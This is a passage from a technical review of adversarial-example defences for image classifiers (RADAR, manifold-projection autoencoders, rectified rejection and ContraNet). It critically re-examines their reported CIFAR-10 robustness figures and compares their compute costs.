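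Tramèr's check supports the same conclusion. The VGG-13 classifier mislabels 5.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and its detector missed essentially no attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. Together, these figures give a robust accuracy with detection of about 89% at a perturbation size of 16/255. That implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 8/255, where the record is 73.71%.

Lapid and colleagues tested their detectors on attacks against classifiers that the detectors hadn't been trained with, and detection stayed high. This changed the classifier but not the method of attack. A more informative test would be to attack the finished detector using smaller steps and many restarts, and to try attacks transferred from a second RADAR detector.

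### An autoencoder inside adversarial training

Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, put an autoencoder in front of the classifier during both training and use. Like MagNet's reformer, it replaces each picture with a reconstruction and rejects none, so the results are plain robust accuracies.

They first train the autoencoder, M, to copy clean pictures. On CIFAR-10 it has just three convolutional layers, with 252 weights and biases in total. They then freeze it and run PGD training on the classifier F, computing each attack through both parts:

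min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(F_θ(M(x + δ)), y) ]

The table shows the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. In the last two rows, the network is trained to match a larger network's outputs on clean images, with no adversarial training of its own.

| Training | Autoencoder | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | No | 83.75 | 58.72 | 53.51 | 48.45 |
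| PGD | Yes | 82.34 | 79.21 | 82.19 | 82.20 |
| Copying, no attacks | No | 87.82 | 41.24 | 9.39 | 1.86 |
| Copying, no attacks | Yes | 88.46 | 64.52 | 68.10 | 77.74 |

The 82.20% result comes from tests in which the attacker doesn't know about the autoencoder. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this, and that an attacker who targets both parts would greatly weaken it. The result therefore can't be taken at face value, though it is more than eight points above the CIFAR-10 record and was achieved with a small network and no extra images.

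The last two rows show that adding the autoencoder to a network with no adversarial training raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by 76 points, to within five points of the adversarially trained version. Most of the protection in this test therefore comes from the autoencoder, which the attacker did not account for. FGSM also did more damage to the complete defence than AutoAttack did, although it takes only one step and is usually the weaker attack.

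On Tiny-ImageNet, where Li and colleagues used a larger autoencoder, the gain under AutoAttack was smaller. Accuracy rose from 19.18% to 33.68%.

Their transfer tests are more informative because the attacker has neither defence's weights. They attacked two adversarially trained substitutes and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the ResNet-18. These are the percentage accuracies under transferred AutoAttack. AdaAD is a form of adversarial training in which a small network learns from a larger robust one.

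| Training of the target | Substitute | Without autoencoder | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 110 epochs | ResNet-34 | 61.94 | 63.96 |
| PGD, 110 epochs | VGG-16 | 67.36 | 66.61 |
| PGD, 200 epochs | ResNet-34 | 62.79 | 68.02 |
| PGD, 200 epochs | VGG-16 | 67.71 | 71.09 |
| AdaAD | ResNet-34 | 66.94 | 68.23 |
| AdaAD | VGG-16 | 72.82 | 72.81 |

The autoencoder raised accuracy by about five percentage points at best and lowered it slightly in two of the six cases. Li and colleagues describe a rise from 63.96% to 68.02%, but both networks have the autoencoder and differ in how long they were trained.

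The transfer results also show that the white-box accuracy is too high, because a transferred attack lowered accuracy more than the direct one. The 110-epoch network kept 82.20% accuracy when the attacker had its weights, but only 63.96% when the attacker used a different network.

The missing experiment is AutoAttack on the autoencoder and classifier together. It would take little work, since the training procedure already computes PGD attacks through both. The autoencoder only adds three layers to the front of the network, so the result would probably be close to the 48.45% that PGD training achieves without the autoencoder.

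Li and colleagues suggest hiding the chosen autoencoder among many others and keeping spares to swap in if an attacker discovers it. A similar measure didn't protect MagNet from attackers who trained their own copies.

### Letting a robust classifier reject

A robust classifier already produces a score that can serve for rejection: its confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, measured how much this helps a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They set the threshold to reject 5% of the correctly labelled pictures and reported accuracy on the pictures that remained, here in per cent:

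| Training | Pictures | No rejection | Rejection by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 95.36 | 98.40 |
| Ordinary | Ten-step PGD | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 82.67 | 87.39 |
| Adversarial | Ten-step PGD | 53.58 | 57.23 |

This table has all four measurements, although the attack was not designed to evade the rejection rule. Adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the robustness. Confidence is useless as a detector on the ordinary network because PGD produces wrong answers with high confidence. On the adversarially trained network, detection by confidence adds less than four points.

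Even that small gain is overstated. The rule rejects 5% of correctly labelled pictures, but it also rejects clean pictures that the classifier gets wrong, so the clean figures for the robust network imply an FPR of about 10% rather than 5%. The share of clean pictures accepted and correctly labelled falls from 82.7% to 78.5%. If the rule also rejects 5% of the correctly labelled attacked pictures, the share of attacks that are mislabelled and accepted falls from 46.4% to 38.0%.

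Pang and colleagues wanted a better score. The ideal one is what they call true confidence, the probability the network gives to the correct label. With it, accuracy under PGD would be 88.75%, but computing it requires knowing the answer. They therefore added a small auxiliary head, A, to estimate it from the classifier's last hidden features:

rectified confidence = confidence × A(x)

The head trains alongside the classifier on the same attacked pictures, and its loss pushes rectified confidence towards true confidence.

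The two scores together can provably separate right answers from wrong ones. The proof assumes that A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, which is the true confidence divided by the confidence c.

- If the label is right, the ideal value is 1, so rectified confidence is at least c(1 − ξ/2).
- If the label is wrong, true confidence is at most 1 − c, so rectified confidence is at most 1 − c(1 − ξ/2).

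When c is greater than 1/(2 − ξ), the first number is above one half and the second is below it. With ξ = 0.1, for example, the rule works for every picture with confidence above about 53%.

However, the proof assumes that A is accurate on the attacked picture, and an attacker can search for pictures on which A is inaccurate. Even against an attack that ignored the head, only about half of the attacked pictures in one test met the conditions.

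The new score helped little in practice. The attack in the next table is PGD with 100 steps and ten restarts. It again targets only the classifier, and the rejection rule is the same. CCAT trains the classifier to be less confident on attacked images. *ATRO* (2020) trains a classifier and a separate rejection function together, against attacks on both.

| Training | Rejection score | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
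|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Confidence | 86.52 | 57.30 | 34.77 |
| PGD | Rectified | 86.91 | 58.21 | 35.32 |
| TRADES | Confidence | 86.07 | 57.62 | 37.55 |
| TRADES | Rectified | 86.47 | 58.52 | 38.06 |
| CCAT | Confidence | 92.44 | 51.68 | 45.12 |
| CCAT | Rectified | 94.12 | 53.89 | 48.02 |
| ATRO | Its own | 73.42 | 36.04 | 21.37 |

Rectified confidence beat plain confidence by about one point at a perturbation size of 8/255 with PGD and TRADES training, and by about two with CCAT. ATRO did worst, although its training attacks were the most like those of an attacker who knows about the defence.

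CCAT's robustness depends on the attack, although its clean accuracy and its result at 16/255 look attractive. When Pang and colleagues replaced PGD with an attack that tries many target labels, CCAT's accuracy at 8/255 fell from 51.68% to 34.21%, while that of PGD training with rectified confidence fell only from 58.21% to 56.18%.

In the paper, rectified rejection raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.62% to 84.32%, a far larger gain than under PGD. This result needs care because AutoAttack returns the original clean picture whenever it fails. The rejection rule therefore only had to separate successful attacks from untouched pictures, which is easier than separating successful attacks from failed ones.

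Pang and colleagues also attacked the classifier and the rejection head together. They report that their method still did better than the alternatives, and that evading both parts took changes about 2.6 times as large in the ℓ∞ norm as fooling the classifier alone. But an attack counted as successful only if the altered picture scored above the median of the training pictures. A detector with that threshold would reject about half of all clean pictures, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works at a usable FPR.

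Researchers who later retested rectified rejection found a weakness using only attacks that were not designed to evade it. On CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 5%, the method stopped 57.15% of PGD attacks but only 11.92% of CW attacks. They suggest that it loses its advantage on attacks it was not trained on.

### Redrawing the picture from the robust classifier's label

That rerun comes from *What You See is Not What the Network Infers* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2022). The paper's own detector, ContraNet, uses class-conditional reconstruction but takes only the label from the classifier, so it can protect an ordinary or robust classifier without retraining it.

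An encoder summarises the picture's colours and textures, and a generator redraws the picture from that summary and the predicted label. If a classifier mistakes a lorry sign for a speed limit sign, the generator tries to draw a speed limit sign in the same colours. ContraNet then runs three tests, and rejects the picture if it fails any of them:

- A trained network compares the picture and the copy. Its training includes PGD attacks.
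- A fixed formula compares them pixel by pixel.
- Another network judges whether the copy looks realistic, since a label that contradicts the picture tends to produce a poor one.

*What You See is Not What the Network Infers* adds ContraNet to four adversarially trained classifiers and tests them with AutoAttack aimed at the classifier alone. For the 2020 WideResNet-70-16 trained without extra data, the share of attacks that failed rose from 57.14% to 84.96%. It rose by between 16 and 26 percentage points for the other three classifiers.

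The paper also reports that clean accuracy rose from 85.28% to 91.73% for the same network. Rejection can't make a classifier label more pictures correctly, so this measure must either leave out rejected pictures or count rejected mistakes as correct. If clean errors and an FPR of 5% are counted as failures, the 84.96% converts to a robust accuracy with detection of at least 65.2%. That is at least eight points higher than the classifier alone, but only against an attacker who ignores the detector.

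Most of this gain comes from ContraNet, because the robust classifiers were the same before and after. It is less clear that ContraNet benefits from a robust classifier. With an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, it stopped 90.58% of PGD attacks and 86.55% of CW attacks at an FPR of 5%, compared with 80% to 85% with robust classifiers under AutoAttack. The comparison is loose because the attacks differ. Running AutoAttack on both kinds of classifier would settle the question.

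A robust classifier's mistakes may be harder for ContraNet to catch. Some of those mistakes come from pictures that have come to resemble the wrong class, and a generator given that class may produce a close copy of the picture. Lapid and colleagues also note that ContraNet's generator has difficulty distinguishing similar classes.

With the ordinary classifier, setting the detection threshold for an FPR of 3% instead of 5% reduced the share of PGD attacks stopped from 90.58% to 81.59%, so almost twice as many got through.

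Lapid and colleagues list ContraNet as stopping 89.8% of defence-aware Orthogonal-PGD attacks at a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%. If this figure is for the ordinary classifier, which mislabels 4.5% of clean pictures, it converts to about 80%. That is close to the 79% that Tramèr's benchmark classifier reached at half the budget. The claim is therefore far more plausible than RADAR's, but it still needs to be tested by someone trying to break the defence.

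### What each addition costs

| Addition | Extra work in training | Extra work for each picture in use |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Train a second full network against 100-step attacks | Run a second network about as large as the classifier |
| Autoencoder in training | Train a small autoencoder, then run every attack through it | Three small layers on CIFAR-10 |
| Rectified rejection | Train a shallow head with the classifier | A shallow head on features the classifier already computes |
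| ContraNet | Train an encoder, a generator and several comparison networks | Redraw the picture and run the comparison networks |

RADAR needs by far the most compute per training step. Each attack step needs gradients from two networks, which takes about four forward passes, so 100 attack steps take about 400. Updating the detector on clean and attacked pictures takes six more. The total is about 15 times the 27 passes of a TRADES training step. Lapid and colleagues used only 50 ImageNet classes because of the compute required.

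ContraNet adds more computation at inference because a generator has to reconstruct every image, including clean ones. Rectified rejection adds little enough computation to include in any adversarial training run, but plain confidence requires nothing extra and is only a point or two less accurate under PGD. A developer can try plain confidence first, then check whether a detector that needs more computation still does better when the attacker targets it too.
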